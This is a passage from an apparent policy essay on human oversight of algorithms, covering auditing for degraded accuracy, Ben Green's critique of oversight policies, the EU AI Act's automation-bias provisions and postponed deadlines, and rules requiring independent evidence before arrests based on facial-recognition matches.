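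Choosing the limit beforehand matters because once a tool starts failing, the people who depend on it have reasons to explain its errors away. A written limit wouldn't have stopped British police chiefs from going back to a looser match threshold, but they would have had to overrule it openly.

An average can hide a decline that affects only some people. If a group makes up 10% of cases, an auditor who checks 5 outputs a day sees one from that group every other day, and needs 196 days to collect 98 of them. She can shorten the wait by checking more cases from groups where the software is known to make more mistakes.

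The hardest part is often finding out whether the tool was right. A hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and that wait is added to the 20 days. Police never get a reliable answer in some cases. A force could audit searches where fingerprints later confirmed the person's identity, but those cases may be easier than the rest, so the audit would probably overstate the software's accuracy.

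### Can reviewers be the safeguard at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. He doubts that training can eliminate automation bias. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

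Green would shift the main responsibility to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification. After adoption, the agency would have to keep monitoring the system.

One reply is that reviewers are poor safeguards but not useless. Peters and Scharlau's participants rejected about half of the wrong advice they received, all of which would have gone through without them. Green could accept this, since he objects mainly to treating a reviewer as sufficient reason to use a doubtful tool. In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, agreed that overseers are unreliable and proposed designing institutions around distrust of them, for example by having several people decide together and requiring overseers to justify their decisions.

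Institutions also fail, as the hospitals that never checked their models and Anthropic's inadequate tests showed. An audit also comes too late for the person whose case is being decided today. If an agency suspended individual review because it had a good audit, it would know how many wrong arrests it was making but would have no reviewer to try to prevent them.

The disagreement is narrower if we separate catching individual mistakes from noticing that a tool has got worse. A reviewer can catch a mistake in a single case, which an error rate would not reveal. She is badly placed to notice a decline, but an institution can pool cases from all its reviewers and pay to find out the correct answers. Green's argument is therefore strongest for quiet degradation, and weakest for mistakes that a reviewer has the evidence, time and authority to correct.

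### What the AI Act requires

European law relies mostly on the reviewer to notice when a tool is failing. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor a system's operation, detect unexpected performance, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

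Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on awareness of automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will achieve much. Awareness is a weak remedy, as Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction also suggests. Providers have the duty to enable awareness, but deployers, the organisations that use the systems, decide how many cases and how much time each reviewer gets. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but the Act does not require deployers to enable awareness of automation bias.

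Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator often can't prove that an overseer relied too much on a system without knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being prepared refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk instead of only requiring awareness of it.

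The Act has some firmer rules. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, which includes many police face searches, two competent people must separately verify it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The Act doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from the second. Deployers must also monitor how a high-risk system operates, though they don't have to audit a random sample or set an error rate at which they will stop using it.

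None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those used by police, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the technical standards before the rules took effect.

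### Independent evidence before an arrest

Some rules limit what police can do with a facial recognition match, however carefully they have reviewed it. The AI Act will forbid police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a facial recognition search. Since October 2024, Maryland has required independent evidence in addition to a match before police can establish probable cause. Detroit's settlement goes further and requires independent evidence before a line-up.

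Two bills in Florida would have done the same in 2026, but neither received a hearing, according to Right on Crime, a conservative campaign for criminal-justice reform. The campaign describes the arrest of Beau Burgess, whom Orlando police had matched, using a decades-old mugshot, to a man wanted for fraud at a hotel. A hotel employee then picked him from a line-up. Burgess's timecard showed he had been at work 70 miles away. Under Orlando's policy, a match was already only a lead and not probable cause, but police did not need other evidence before holding a line-up, so the employee's choice could serve as confirmation.

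A rule of this kind protects people even if nobody notices that the software has got worse, because the other evidence doesn't depend on the software. Suppose police may arrest a candidate only if phone records place him near the crime, and that such records exist for 80% of culprits and 5% of innocent candidates:

| Candidates who are the culprit | Innocent people among those arrested on a match alone | Innocent people among those arrested with phone evidence |
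|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 4% |

The drawback is that police can't arrest the fifth of culprits without such records until they find other evidence. The rule also lets the department detect the decline by tracking the share of candidates whom phone records don't support, which would rise from 28% to 50%.
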